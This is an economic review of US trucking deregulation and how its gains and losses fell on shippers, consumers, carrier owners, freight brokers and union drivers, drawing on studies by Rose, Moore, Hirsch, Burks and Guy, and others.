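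Bargaining power and costs each explain part of this. A truck on a busy route fills up quickly, so each ton is cheaper to move. Under the ICC, carriers could not easily lower the rate on such a route without lowering it on quieter routes of the same length. Once carriers could price each route separately, shippers on busy routes stopped paying for capacity they did not use. Small shippers later recovered some of the difference by using logistics firms, which combine many customers' freight and negotiate on their behalf.

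Other shippers gained by giving up their own trucks. Before reform, private fleets carried half of the nation's truckload freight. Winston estimates that by 1998 hiring a carrier cost about 25 percent less than running a private fleet. Average rates don't reflect this gain, because these companies never paid the old regulated rate.

Morrison and Winston also found that rates had fallen by as much as carriers' costs. This suggests that shippers got nearly all of the carriers' savings, as one would expect when new carriers can easily enter the market. They estimated that shippers gained more than $18 billion a year net in 1996 dollars, or roughly $68 per American, counting the benefits of faster and more reliable delivery. Allen and colleagues had earlier given $10 billion to $11 billion a year as the credible range for savings from the 1980 Act.

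Most studies did not find the loss of service that opponents had predicted for small towns. The ICC reported in 1982 that the Act had not harmed shippers in small and isolated communities and may have helped them. In 1984 Richard Beilock and James Freeman found that small rural shippers were, if anything, more enthusiastic about deregulation than larger urban ones. Rose cites a 1985 review that found no deterioration in service and, in many cases, significant improvements. More than 90 percent of the California fruit and vegetable shippers in the 1985 survey reported service as good as before or better, and small and large firms gave similar answers.

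Some of the evidence is weak, because the ICC was judging its own policy and the studies date from the first few years after deregulation. Moore points out that the agency handled 390 complaints against truckers in 1976 and 40 in 1981. But freight was in a slump in 1981, and a shipper who can switch carriers has less reason to complain to a regulator. Still, if revenue from busy routes had been subsidizing service to small towns, carriers would have dropped the towns or raised rates there sharply when the subsidy ended. The studies report neither as a general pattern.

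### Smaller stocks and faster delivery

Besides paying lower rates, shippers could save by holding less stock. A shop that sells $10,000 of goods a day and gets a delivery every ten days holds $50,000 of stock on average. If a carrier can deliver every five days, the shop needs only $25,000. If holding stock costs 20 percent of its value a year in interest, space and spoilage, the shop saves $5,000 a year, even at the same freight rate. A factory with reliable deliveries can also keep fewer spare parts on the shelf.

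Moore calls the fall in inventories one of the major gains from trucking reform. According to Econlib, US inventories fell from 14 percent of gross national product in 1981 to 10.8 percent in 1987, and one study attributed a saving of about $62 billion to better transport under the trucking and rail Acts. The Department of Transportation more cautiously estimated savings of $38 billion to $56 billion a year for shipping, merchandising and inventories combined.

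These are the least reliable numbers in the literature. A drop of 3.2 points in 1987 would come to about $150 billion, so the $62 billion presumably covers only the part that the study credited to transport, and Moore does not explain how the study calculated that part. The base year is also a problem, because a recession began in 1981 and unsold goods pile up in a recession, which raises stocks relative to output. It is also unclear whether better trucking led companies to hold less stock or the reverse, since Allen and colleagues list the move to just-in-time stocks among the reasons that trucking grew. Computers would have helped companies hold less stock in any case. Better trucking surely made some of the reduction possible, and Moore's shippers did report better service more often than worse, but nobody has convincingly estimated how much of the reduction it caused.

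### From the shipper to the shopper

Even a large fall in freight rates makes a small difference to the price of most goods. Suppose trucking accounts for 5 percent, or 10 cents, of the price of a $2 box of cereal. If trucking rates fall by 20 percent and the saving is passed on in full, the price drops by 2 cents to $1.98. US consumer prices rose by more than 10 percent in 1980 and again in 1981, so the box would have gone up by about 20 cents a year anyway. The 2-cent saving would have appeared, if at all, as a slightly smaller increase.

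Allen and colleagues estimated the effect on prices across the whole economy with an input-output model, a table of how many cents' worth of each industry's product goes into a dollar's worth of every other's. When trucking rates inside Texas fall, a cannery there pays less to bring in vegetables and cartons. The carton maker has also paid less for its paper, so the cartons themselves become cheaper. The model adds up these effects for 73 industries in 28 states and groups of states. Allen and colleagues started from the rate gaps in the triads and assumed that all 20 high-rate states deregulate at once.

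In the results for Texas, the price of sugar and confectionery falls 1.8 percent, canned and frozen food 1.4 percent, dairy products 1.1 percent, clothing 0.3 percent and services 0.02 percent. In Pennsylvania, where the rate gap was smaller, canned and frozen food falls 0.2 percent. Over the country as a whole the gain comes to $2.863 billion a year in 1988 dollars, about $12 a person. Texas receives 26.5 percent of it, and $611 million goes to states outside the 20, whose residents buy goods made or moved in the regulated ones. (Moore gives $5 billion to $12 billion, for what was probably the same research project.)

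These are useful estimates of how much freight costs matter, but they don't show whether companies pass the savings on. The model assumes perfect competition, so every industry's price equals its cost and each firm in the chain passes on all its savings. The assumption also leaves carriers with no profits to lose, so the $2.863 billion gain includes some money that in reality would have come from Texas truckers and their drivers. If food manufacturers and grocers had each passed on 80 percent of the savings instead, the price of canned food in Texas would have fallen by 0.9 percent.

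Nobody appears to have measured how much of the saving reached retail prices, and claims that consumers benefited are inferences. Rose writes that the benefits to shippers were "presumably passed on to final consumers". The FTC states that deregulation lowered the retail cost of goods to the extent that transport was part of that cost, but offers no price data. Daniel and Kleit refer to the "sizable gains to consumers" in earlier studies, but the trucking studies they cite measured freight rates and shippers' savings.

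Comparing food prices in Texas and Florida could have tested whether the savings reached consumers. Congress ended state control of trucking rates from the start of 1995, but Florida had already ended its own in 1980. If Allen and colleagues were right about freight costs and competition, canned food in Texas should have become about 1.4 percent cheaper relative to canned food in Florida over the following few years. An effect that small would be difficult to find among ordinary swings in food prices, which may be why the studies don't measure retail prices.

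The claim that shippers and manufacturers kept the savings from lower freight rates has some merit. Companies do not reprice a product each time a minor cost falls by a cent or two, and many of the manufacturers with the largest freight discounts sold branded goods with few close rivals. A shipper that negotiated a better rate than its competitors did not need to pass on the difference.

Shippers could have kept the whole saving only by avoiding competition over it at every stage, for years. Most of the fall in freight rates reached whole industries at once. In the standard models, buyers get most of a saving like that, and even a monopolist with straight-line demand passes on half. If manufacturers and retailers each passed on between 50 and 90 percent, consumers received between 25 and 81 percent of what shippers saved. The upper part of that range seems more likely for groceries and other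 goods with many sellers, particularly by the 1990s, when companies had had time to adjust. That judgement is based on theory, and someone who thinks brands and big buyers weaken competition could reasonably choose a lower number.

The growth of large retailers makes it harder to tell how much of the savings reached consumers. A national chain ships in bulk on busy routes, so it got bigger freight discounts than an independent shop did. It could keep the difference as profit or use it to undercut the independents. If it undercut them, shoppers gained by switching stores, but a price index that follows the same products in the same shops would miss that gain. Chains with their own trucks also benefited from the ICC's 1978 ruling on private fleets, which let them seek paying freight for the return trip. Walmart, which had its own fleet, grew from a regional chain in 1980 to the country's largest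 retailer by the early 1990s. Cheaper freight may have helped it expand, but so did its computer systems and hard bargaining with suppliers, and no estimate separates their effects.

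## Carriers: lost operating rights, lower profits and new entrants

Some of the money shippers saved had previously gone to the owners of trucking companies. The owners' loss is easier to measure than most because it was reflected in the prices of operating certificates and trucking company shares.

### What a certificate was worth

A carrier that won a certificate from the ICC paid little beyond legal fees, yet certificates resold for large sums. Associated Transport carried its operating rights on its books at $976,000 and sold them at auction in 1976 for $20.6 million. Kafoglis, in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking*, contrasted such prices with the ICC's claim that truckers earned only a competitive return. If that claim were true, anyone who paid millions for operating rights would earn less than in another business. The ICC approved most applications, but its grants were so narrow that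 a firm wanting a busy route usually had to buy existing rights.

The price reflected the extra profit that buyers expected. In Kafoglis's example, a trucker would be content with a 10 percent return but earns 12 percent at regulated rates. On $80,000 of trucks, that is $1,600 a year more than the trucker needs. An investor who wants 10 percent would pay $16,000 for the right to receive $1,600 every year. Breen gives the general formula:

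value = R₁/(1+r) + R₂/(1+r)² + R₃/(1+r)³ + …

Here R is the extra profit expected each year, and r is the return on other investments of similar risk. If buyers expected the extra profit to end after three years, the same certificate would be worth only about $4,000. A certificate could therefore lose most of its value before any rule changed.

A trucker who bought that certificate for $16,000 would have $96,000 invested and earn $9,600, an ordinary 10 percent return, because the extra profit had gone to the seller. When certificates lost their value, recent buyers lost the money they had paid, while carriers that had received certificates free in the 1930s and later sold them kept the gain.

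A carrier with a roundabout route could buy another firm's certificate to shorten it, so part of the price reflected savings in fuel and time rather than monopoly profit. Kafoglis thought such purchases explained part of the trade in certificates.

Moore (1983), in *Rail and Truck Reform*, collected sale prices of operating rights from the trade press and ICC files. In 1982 dollars, the average was $398,000 in 1975, $579,000 in 1976, $370,000 in 1978 and $55,000 in 1979. Rose, citing later work by Moore, describes a fall from $500,000 in the mid-1970s to $15,000 in 1982. The 1979 drop is better evidence because it is based on 24 sales, while the 1982 average is based on two.

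The recession cannot explain that drop in certificate prices. Freight tonnage peaked in 1979, a year before the Motor Carrier Act. Breen adds that a slump cuts profits for a year or two, but a certificate's price reflects the profits expected in every future year, so only an end to protection would make it nearly worthless.

In December 1980 the body that sets US accounting standards told carriers to write off their certificates. The 100 largest carriers took charges totaling $431.5 million, including $33.9 million at Consolidated Freightways and $30.9 million at Yellow Freight. These sums understate the certificates' loss in market value, because carriers had recorded only what they had paid for them, and many had paid nothing.

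Taxpayers bore some of the cost. The Senate Finance Committee's *1981-82 Miscellaneous Tax Bills V* (1981) includes a bill to let carriers deduct the value of their lost operating rights from their taxable income, and Congress enacted such a deduction in 1981, spread over five years. Carriers had $785 million of certificates on their books in mid-1980. Deducting all of it at the 46 percent corporate tax rate would have saved them about $360 million.

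### How much investors expected to lose

Certificate prices exist only for certificates that were sold, and they leave out anything carriers gained from being free to choose their routes. Share prices reflect the value of unsold certificates as well as any such gains, because they depend on all the profit investors expect. Rose therefore used an event study in 1985 to measure the owners' loss.

An event study starts with the dates when news reached investors. Rose used announcements from 1977 to 1981, including actions by the ICC and Congress. The news of those years included the ICC chairman's call in November 1978 for the agency to give up much of its control, and the launch of the Carter-Kennedy bill in June 1979.

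The next step is to estimate how each share normally moves with the stock market. Suppose a carrier's share usually rises 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent. On the day of an announcement the market rises 0.5 percent, so the share should rise 0.6 percent. If the share falls 2 percent instead, its abnormal return is minus 2.6 percent. Adding up the abnormal returns over all the announcements gives the total effect of the news, as long as nothing else important happened to truckers on the same days.

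Rose found that deregulation announcements reduced the value of trucking firms by 8 to 19 percent. The 32 carriers in the study lost more than $872 million in value in 1986 dollars, or 8 percent of a year's revenue.

That single loss covers all future years. At a 10 percent rate of return, it equals about $87 million a year, or 0.8 percent of revenue. Investors value companies on profit after tax, so the loss before tax would be nearer 1.5 percent of revenue. Deregulation cut freight rates by perhaps 15 to 25 percent. Unless investors badly misjudged what was coming, lost profits account for only a small part of what shippers gained.

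Other event studies found much smaller effects or none. *The Impact of the Motor Carrier Act of 1980* reports that investors expected no significant effect from the Act, while *The Effects of Motor Carrier Deregulation* reports that they expected it to help carriers, especially large and specialised ones.

The conflict is mostly about timing. *Impacts of Deregulation on the Performance of Trucking Firms* (Tang, 1999) breaks down Rose's result by type of news. Shares fell 19.2 percent on the ICC's actions. They fell 3.4 percent on Congress's actions and rose 1.7 percent after the Act, but neither of these two changes was statistically significant. By July 1980, share prices reflected the bad news, and the Act put some limits on what the ICC could do next. A study that looks only at the Act's passage therefore measures only the small part that surprised investors.

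A 1987 study by Schipper, Thompson and Weil also found that shares fell on the ICC's actions, but by only 0.85 percent. That figure may be an average per announcement, in which case twenty announcements would add up to about 17 percent, close to Rose's total. The study also found that shares rose 7.3 percent on the 1981 tax deduction.

### Union contracts and efficiency

Rose found that unionisation, operating efficiency and the type of service a carrier offered all affected the size of its loss. It is not obvious whether unionisation would make the loss larger or smaller.

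Suppose regulation gives two carriers $6 million a year each above what they would earn in an open market. One is non-union, and its owners keep all $6 million. At the other, union drivers receive $4 million of it in higher pay and the owners keep $2 million. If competition then eliminates the $6 million, the non-union owners lose all of it. The union carrier's owners lose only $2 million if the drivers give up their extra $4 million, but $6 million if the contract keeps pay where it was. In that second case, the carrier falls $4 million short of a normal profit and may not survive. The effect of a union on a carrier's share price therefore depended on how much of the extra pay investors expected the Teamsters to give up.

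A carrier with low costs could match a new entrant's rates and still make money, and it could pick up freight from rivals that failed. A carrier whose costs were high only because the ICC required indirect routes could also recover some of its loss once it was free to change them.

### Were there monopoly profits at all?

Before reform, defenders of regulation denied that carriers had any monopoly profits to lose. Some critics agreed, for a different reason. They argued that carriers that cannot compete on price compete in other ways, such as sending out half-empty trucks more often or hiring more salesmen, until the extra cost uses up the extra profit. High rates would then hurt shippers without enriching anyone.

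Reported profits gave some support to the other side. Kafoglis cites *Business Week* figures that put the return on equity in the year to September 1976 at 20.9 percent for trucking companies and 13.7 percent for all industries. But accounting profits are unreliable when a firm's most valuable asset is missing from its books.

The collapse in certificate prices is also inconclusive on its own. Even if certificates were valuable only as a way to repair bad routes, they would have become worthless once the ICC let carriers drive where they liked. But deregulation would then have given the established carriers free what they used to buy, and their shares should have held steady or risen. Their shares fell, so some monopoly profit must have reached the owners. Higher costs could still have absorbed part of the extra revenue, so there may have been waste as well.

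### Profits after 1978

According to Moore, the larger regulated carriers earned a return on investment of 24.0 percent in 1978, 14.5 percent in 1979 and 11.1 percent in 1981. The return was 19.5 percent in the recession year of 1975, so a weak economy doesn't fully explain the drop. Rising diesel prices probably hurt in 1979. Moore notes that truckers still earned about as much in 1979 and 1980 as firms in other industries, as one would expect if competition had removed only excess profits.

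Corsi and Stowers, whose results Tang summarises, found that carriers' operating costs per mile fell 31.6 percent between 1977 and 1987, while their revenue per mile fell 33 percent. Because margins in trucking are thin, even this small gap can greatly reduce profit. If a carrier had costs of $95 for every $100 of revenue in 1977, the same changes would leave it with costs of $65 and revenue of $67, so its profit would fall from $5 to $2. Shippers would pay $33 less, made up of the whole $30 fall in costs and $3 of the carrier's old profit.

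Profits fell mainly in LTL carriage, where the old rules had been strictest. Winston and co-authors estimated in 1990 that deregulation cost LTL carriers $5.3 billion a year, while truckload carriers gained slightly. The LTL figure makes sense only as a comparison with a hypothetical 1980s in which carriers cut their costs while the ICC still held up their rates. It is too large to be a fall from profits the carriers were actually making. According to Breen, the larger general-freight carriers, the core of the LTL business, had total shareholders' equity of only $3.3 billion in 1980.

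Nelly and Taylor, in *The Process of Post Regulatory Changes and Industry Development*, found that profit margins and returns on capital tended to decline for both established carriers and entrants, but that shareholders in established firms did not earn lower returns as new carriers went public. These findings are compatible because investors who buy after a share price has fallen can still earn a normal return.

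### Failures, and who took over

The Heritage Foundation, using Transportation Department figures, counts 67 failures of intercity trucking companies in 1979, 125 in 1980 and 549 in 1984. The number of general-freight carriers rose from 18,045 in 1980 to 30,481 at the end of 1984. So the annual failure rate rose from a very low base, roughly 0.7 percent in 1980, to roughly 1.8 percent in 1984.

Rose argues that a high failure rate was to be expected during the transition because regulation had kept some inefficient firms in business, others adapted too slowly, and many new entrants were small and inexperienced. These failures did not mean that the industry as a whole was unprofitable, since investors were still willing to finance new carriers.

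The Teamsters counted 416 unionised carriers that closed between August 1980 and June 1981, far more than the official total for 1980. Breen doubts that their list matches the firms the ICC regulated. The 1980 pension law probably also kept some failing carriers open. Under that law, a carrier that left a shared union fund owed its part of the fund's shortfall, even if that exceeded everything it owned. Transport Motor Express, for example, owed over $8 million when it shut down and had a net worth of $3.6 million.

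Some of the strongest carriers also eventually failed. In 1988 Rose described Yellow, Roadway and Consolidated Freightways, then the three largest, as low-cost firms competing hard for traffic. Consolidated went bankrupt in 2002. Yellow, which had bought Roadway in 2003, went bankrupt in 2023. Deregulation cannot fully explain a collapse 43 years later, and Yellow had large debts from buying competitors. But according to FreightWaves' *Mom and pops are taking significant share of trucking industry*, non-union carriers had been winning freight from higher-cost union carriers since 1980, and the firms that replaced bankrupt union carriers were almost never unionised.

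Sometimes the old carrier and its replacement had the same owner. Consolidated's parent company started a non-union LTL carrier, Con-Way, in 1983 and spun off the old union business in 1996. XPO, now one of the five largest LTL carriers, bought Con-Way in 2015. Shareholders who kept their stake in the parent had moved their money to the growing part of the industry, but Consolidated's drivers could not take their seniority to Con-Way.

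### Truckload and LTL

The truckload segment became less concentrated after deregulation, although opponents of reform had predicted that a few large firms would take over. The eight largest truckload carriers took 22 percent of the segment's revenue in 1977 and 19 percent in 1987, according to Corsi and Stowers. Phenomenal World puts the share of the top carriers, including Knight-Swift and J.B. Hunt, at about 4 percent today. A driver with a licence and a leased truck can enter the business, so any carrier that raises its rates invites new competition.

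LTL became more concentrated, with the four largest carriers' share of revenue rising from 18 percent in 1977 to 37 percent in 1987. A new LTL carrier needs terminals and enough freight to fill the trailers that run between them. If a nightly trailer between two terminals costs $1,000 to run, each shipment costs $100 when there are ten on board and $50 when there are twenty. An entrant with ten shipments cannot match the rates of an established carrier with twenty without losing money.

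National shares can mislead, however. Rose points out that if ten carriers served every route in the country and together earned all the revenue, every shipper would still have ten choices. Before reform, few LTL carriers reached the whole country. According to figures Breen quotes for 1976, four firms typically carried 60 to 65 percent of the freight on a major route. Carriers grew after 1980 partly by moving into each other's territory, which could raise their national share while giving shippers more choice. Nobody collected the route-by-route data needed to settle the question for the 1980s.

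The evidence for the 1990s is indirect. Tang calculated Tobin's q, the market value of a firm divided by the cost of replacing its assets, for listed trucking companies. A monopolist's q should be well above 1, because investors pay for its monopoly profits as well as its assets. The average was 1.10 in 1991 and 1.04 in 1997, and for the three largest firms it fell from 1.19 to 0.95. Investors, at least, did not see these carriers as earning monopoly profits.

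The five largest LTL carriers now have about 40 percent of the segment's revenue. The four largest had close to that share in 1987, so most of the concentration seems to have come in the first decade after deregulation. LTL is still the part of trucking where owners have the best chance of keeping cost savings, because a rival has to build or buy a network before it can undercut them.

### Freight brokers

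A freight broker finds a carrier for a shipper's load and keeps the difference between what the shipper pays and what the carrier receives. Brokers arranged less than 6 percent of truckload freight in 2000 and 19 percent in 2018, according to FreightWaves. They now arrange about a third of trucking shipments, according to Phenomenal World.

Deregulation created much of the demand for freight brokers. It filled the industry with tiny carriers that had trucks but no sales staff, and shippers did not want to deal with thousands of them. For years brokers mostly got the loads that nobody else wanted. As brokers invested in software and sales teams, shippers began to give them better freight, which gave small carriers access to customers they could not have reached themselves.

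Brokers cannot have taken much of the original savings, because rates had already fallen a long way before brokers handled much freight. Whether they have taken a share since depends on what their margin pays for. Suppose a shipper pays $2,000 for a load and the broker passes on $1,700. If the carrier would otherwise have spent $300 finding the load, the broker has taken nothing from anyone. But if the broker could do that work for $200, it keeps $100 that competition might have given to the shipper or the carrier. If brokers handled a third of all loads at a 15 percent margin, they would receive 5 percent of what shippers spend, and only part of that would be profit.

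Competition among brokers has probably kept that fraction small, and brokers' share prices fell in 2026 on investors' fears that AI would do the matching more cheaply. But in May 2026 the Supreme Court allowed states to hold brokers that choose unsafe carriers liable for accidents, and the head of FreightWaves expects brokers' insurance costs to rise five to ten times. If that drives out the smaller brokers, the remaining ones will find it easier to widen their margins.

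## Union drivers: how much of their premium was lost

Trucking companies had shared the extra money from regulated rates with Teamsters members, so deregulation threatened drivers' incomes as well as profits. A driver might keep a union job at lower pay, lose it and find only non-union work, or retire on a pension from a fund that fewer employers paid into each year. Economists know most about the pay of drivers who kept their jobs, because surveys record wages better than careers.

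### Rose's test

Regulation may explain union drivers' high wages, but union carriers may also have attracted better drivers, or the Teamsters may have been able to win the same contracts without the ICC's help. Rose's 1987 study used deregulation to tell these explanations apart, treating it as an outside shock that cut carriers' surplus for reasons unrelated to their drivers. Union drivers' pay should have fallen with the surplus if they had been sharing it, and held steady if they were simply better at the job.

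The evidence came from the Current Population Survey, a household survey that the US government uses to measure unemployment and that also asks about occupation, pay and union membership. Rose compared union drivers at for-hire carriers, non-union drivers at for-hire carriers, and drivers outside the regulated industry, such as those in private fleets. A recession would lower pay in all three groups, so a fall confined to union drivers would point to deregulation. The comparison also tested a newer theory that non-union workers share in profits. For example, a non-union carrier might have paid extra to keep the Teamsters out, in which case its drivers would have lost pay too.

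The union premium, the percentage by which union drivers out-earned comparable non-union drivers, fell from 50 percent to less than 30 percent. Rose found no significant evidence that the other two groups had shared the rent.

A fall in the union premium from 50 to 30 percent cuts union pay by about 13 percent, not 20, if non-union pay stays the same. If non-union drivers earn $10 an hour, for example, union drivers go from $15 to $13. Hendricks and Sassalos, reviewing the effects of deregulation on several unionised industries, put the cut in Rose's study at about 14 percent. For a full-time driver on the pre-reform average of $12.45 an hour, a 14 percent cut is about $3,500 a year in 1985 dollars. Rose estimated the total loss at $950 million to $1.6 billion a year.

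Rose's estimate that the union received 65 to 76 percent of the industry's rents fits the estimates of drivers' losses, which range from $950 million to $1.6 billion. If the low figure was 65 percent of the total, the owners had been receiving about $510 million a year. If the high figure was 76 percent, they had been receiving almost exactly the same amount. The uncertainty about the split therefore seems to come from uncertainty about how much drivers lost.

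Rose's estimate divides the rent between union drivers and owners, but other employees may have received some of it. Peoples (1998), in *Deregulation and the Labor Market*, found that managers' earnings in four deregulated industries followed the same pattern as those of unionised workers, falling sharply in trucking and barely on the railroads. If regulated rates had also raised trucking managers' pay, the drivers' share of the rent would be somewhat smaller than Rose's figure.

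### Other evidence on pay

*Trucking Regulation, Unionization, and Labor Earnings* (Hirsch 1988) used the same survey for 1973 to 1985 and got similar results. The premium fell from 48 percent to 30 percent, according to *Competition drives the trucking industry* (Engel 1998), a review for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Union drivers' real pay averaged $12.45 an hour in 1973–78 and $11.15 in 1979–85, a drop of 10 percent, while non-union pay hardly changed. The eventual cut was probably larger, because the later average includes 1979 and 1980, when most drivers were still working under contracts negotiated before the Act.

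Both studies used the same survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But Hirsch also found that the premium narrowed mainly at for-hire carriers, which the ICC had regulated, and in the regions where non-union companies were most common. A general decline in union strength would have narrowed it more evenly. Non-union drivers' pay moved much like that of non-union machine operators and similar workers across the economy.

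Henrickson and Wilson, however, used company records in *Compensation, unionization, and deregulation in the motor carrier industry* (2008) and found that deregulation had very little effect on average compensation at the union carriers that survived. Compensation at non-union carriers fell much more, so the union premium among survivors went up.

Part of the conflict arises because companies count benefits as compensation, while the household survey's pay questions leave them out. Suppose a union driver's wage falls from $15 to $13 an hour while the employer's spending on health cover and pensions rises from $3 to $4.50. The survey would show a 13 percent cut, but total compensation would have fallen by less than 3 percent. Something close to this may have happened, since Trick and Peoples (2010), in *Union Wage Premiums Following Intrastate Deregulation*, cite evidence that the real value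 of union drivers' benefits kept growing after 1980 about as fast as before. Rose and Hirsch may therefore have overstated the losses of drivers who kept union jobs.

The rest of the conflict probably comes from measuring compensation only at union carriers that survived. Henrickson and Wilson report a major exodus of union firms. If the weakest union carriers failed and the strongest kept paying the old rates, average compensation at the remaining ones could hold steady while thousands of drivers at the failed carriers lost their whole premium.

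The household survey also has a flaw, which works in the opposite direction. According to Trick and Peoples, when a driver declined to report earnings before 1980, the survey could fill the gap with the earnings of a non-union worker in another job and industry. This would have understated union drivers' pay before reform and hidden part of the later fall.

### LTL and truckload drivers

A bigger problem with the survey is that it does not record whether a driver worked for an LTL or a truckload carrier. Suppose union drivers earn 50 percent more than non-union drivers at both kinds of carrier, and half of the union drivers work at each. After reform, truckload drivers lose the whole premium and LTL drivers keep all of it. The average premium across both groups falls from 50 percent to 25. A researcher who saw only that average could conclude that the typical union driver lost half the premium,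 although no driver did.

Burks and Guy (2012), in *What Are Over-the-Road Truckers Paid For?*, found that the union premium and the share of drivers in the union both fell sharply in truckload after deregulation. In less-than-truckload (LTL), the premium held and union coverage fell slowly. They used older data that earlier researchers lacked to compare average annual earnings company by company. They looked only at long-distance tractor-trailer drivers whom for-hire carriers paid by the mile, who do nearly the same work whichever kind of carrier employs them.

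This is hard to explain by rent-sharing alone, because the ICC's rules had raised rates most in LTL, so LTL drivers should have had the most to lose. LTL remained harder to enter after 1980, so its carriers might still have had some monopoly profit to share, but they accounted for most of the trucking profits that disappeared. Burks and Guy tested continuing rents from the freight market as an explanation and rejected it. They also rejected the explanations that LTL drivers were more able or had worse working conditions.

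They attribute the union's survival in LTL to a quasi-rent, the return on an investment that its owner cannot easily recover. A truckload carrier's main asset is its trucks, which it can sell to another carrier at close to their value. An LTL carrier has terminals and a network of scheduled runs between them. Say the network has to earn $10 million a year to repay what the carrier spent on it, but the carrier would earn only $4 million a year if it sold the network and invested the money elsewhere. The carrier will keep operating as long as it earns more than $4 million, so a union that can stop the whole network with a strike can bargain for part of the other $6 million. But the carrier would not build a new terminal on those terms, so the union's gain lasts only until the old network wears out or a non-union rival builds its own.

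Burks and Guy give a different reason why LTL drivers earned more than truckload drivers in general. A truckload driver rarely sees a colleague, while an LTL road driver works out of terminals alongside dockworkers and local drivers, and notices if the company pays them much more. They conclude that concern for fairness between groups of employees kept LTL road pay up.

One set of figures seems to contradict them. According to Engel, the transport researchers Corsi and Stowers found that compensation per employee fell 25 percent in LTL between 1977 and 1987 and almost not at all in truckload. But that average covers everyone on the payroll, including dockworkers and office staff, and it falls when non-union LTL carriers such as Con-Way grow. So average LTL pay could fall while union road drivers kept their lead over non-union ones. In truckload, few employees had a union premium to lose.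 Truck-stop surveys in GAO's *Effects Of Regulatory Reform On Unemployment In The Trucking Industry* (1982) found that 27 percent of drivers for irregular-route common carriers, which mostly hauled truckloads, were in a union in 1978, compared with 84 percent of those for regular-route carriers, the core of LTL.

These studies suggest that union truckload drivers lost most of their premium and union LTL drivers lost much less, at least while their employers stayed open. If so, Rose's 14 percent is an average across two groups that fared very differently.

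### Why a premium remained

A premium of nearly 30 percent in a business with thousands of competing carriers still needs explaining. Some of it may reward skill or reliability that surveys do not record. A carrier that pays well can choose among applicants, and may pick those with clean accident records. Researchers can check this by following individual drivers as they move between union and non-union jobs. If drivers who earn $13 in union jobs typically earn $12 after moving to non-union ones, most of the gap between the average union and non-union driver comes from differences between the drivers themselves.

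Trick and Peoples report that Hirsch's 1993 article and his 1998 chapter with David Macpherson both found that unmeasured differences among drivers explained part of the premium, though a large part remained. This affects the size of the drivers' loss, because drivers whose carrier stops paying for skill can take that skill to another employer, but drivers whose extra pay came from the union contract cannot take the contract with them.

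Trick and Peoples themselves looked for rents that had outlived the 1980 Act in the states that kept their own controls until 1995. If those controls still generated rent, the for-hire premium in the regulated states should have dropped after 1995, much as Rose found nationally after 1980. Using the Current Population Survey for 1983 to 2006, they estimated, separately for each year and for for-hire and private drivers, an equation of this form:

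ln(weekly pay) = worker and region + a × union + b × union in a strict state + c × union in a partly regulated state

The first term stands for age, schooling, hours, region and similar factors, along with the state's own type of regulation. In a strictly regulated state the union premium depends on a + b. Because the equation uses logarithms, a sum of 0.34 means a premium of about 40 percent.

| Union premium | Before 1995 | After 1995 |
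|---|---|---|
| For-hire drivers, strictly regulated states | 33 to 45%, no trend | fell from 41% to 28% by 2004 |
| For-hire drivers, partly regulated states | slight decline | fell from 45% to 27% by 2005 |
| Private-fleet drivers, strictly regulated states | 36 to 40%, no trend | 33 to 41%, no trend |

In the states that had ended their controls earlier, the premium rose after 1995 for both for-hire and private drivers, so a nationwide decline in union pay cannot explain the fall elsewhere. The lack of change in private fleets also supports the rent explanation, since those fleets never had regulated rates to share with drivers.

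The estimates for single years are unreliable because the smallest for-hire sample contained 288 drivers nationwide, perhaps a quarter of them in a union. The survey also records where drivers live, not whether they haul freight inside the state, so a driver living in Texas might have hauled only interstate loads. Including such drivers would dilute the estimated effect, so the actual fall for drivers on in-state routes may have been larger.

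The study is most useful for showing what a union could get without regulation. In strictly regulated states, the union premium for private-fleet drivers stayed between 33 and 41 percent, and the premium for for-hire drivers ended near 28 percent. Compared with a premium of about 50 percent before reform, these figures suggest that regulation accounted for perhaps 10 to 20 percentage points, and ordinary union bargaining and differences among drivers for the rest.

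Trick and Peoples also checked whether carriers had shared rent with drivers through pensions. In states without controls, union for-hire drivers were 41 percentage points more likely than non-union ones to have an employer pension before 1995, and 44 points more likely afterwards. The end of state regulation did not significantly change the gap among for-hire drivers.

### The jobs that disappeared

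A driver who loses a union job loses the whole premium. In 1981, according to GAO, the average Teamster wage under the National Master Freight Agreement was $12.74 an hour, and non-union drivers in private fleets averaged $8.60. At those averages, moving from the union job to the non-union one meant a 32 percent pay cut, more than twice the cut that Rose's study implies for drivers who stayed in union jobs.

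The Teamsters union told Congress in June 1981 that almost 100,000 of its members had lost their jobs to the recession and the ICC's reforms. GAO found serious flaws in the estimate. The union had surveyed only 37 of its 350 local branches, chosen because officials expected them to cooperate, and its covering letter asked them to show "economic hardship". It counted members who had been laid off for anything from a day to three years, including some who may have been driving for someone else. It also applied the results for general freight to car transporters and tank trucks, which it had not surveyed.

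GAO's own analysis was not much better suited to the question. GAO tried to predict the unemployment rate in trucking from conditions in manufacturing and construction, inflation and factory output. Those factors explained 81 percent of the variation, and adding a variable for the 1980 Act raised this only to 83 percent, so GAO concluded that the recession was the likely cause of the job losses. But a Teamster who lost a $12.74 job and took an $8.60 one counted as employed, so the analysis missed the pay cut. GAO also measured the effect of reform from July 1980, although it reported that the ICC had been easing its rules since 1977.

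More telling, the same report shows that the number of workers under the Master Freight Agreement fell 9 percent between 1970 and 1979, from 306,037 to 277,017, and another 12 percent by 1982, to 242,909. The recession accounts for some of that, but the jobs did not return with the recovery. *Paying the Toll*, published by the union-backed Economic Policy Institute, puts the fall since deregulation at about 42 percent by the early 1990s. It also cites a Teamster tally of 140 carriers under the agreement that had closed. They had employed 175,022 workers, nearly half of the workforce of the larger regulated general-freight carriers in 1979.

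The union kept most of the carriers that stayed in business. In 1991 it represented drivers at almost 70 percent of the large LTL carriers in an industry survey, and at 24 percent of the truckload ones. Its losses came mainly from bankruptcies and new truckload carriers that hired non-union drivers.

Hirsch and Macpherson, as cited by Trick and Peoples, found that union membership among for-hire drivers fell from 55.8 percent just before reform to 24.9 percent in 1995. In private fleets it fell from 34.2 percent to 17.2 percent. Private fleets lost about half of their union share even though the ICC's entry and rate rules had never applied to them, which suggests that unions would have lost ground in trucking without reform. But reform could still affect private fleets, because once for-hire rates had fallen, a company with expensive union drivers could close its fleet and hire a carrier.

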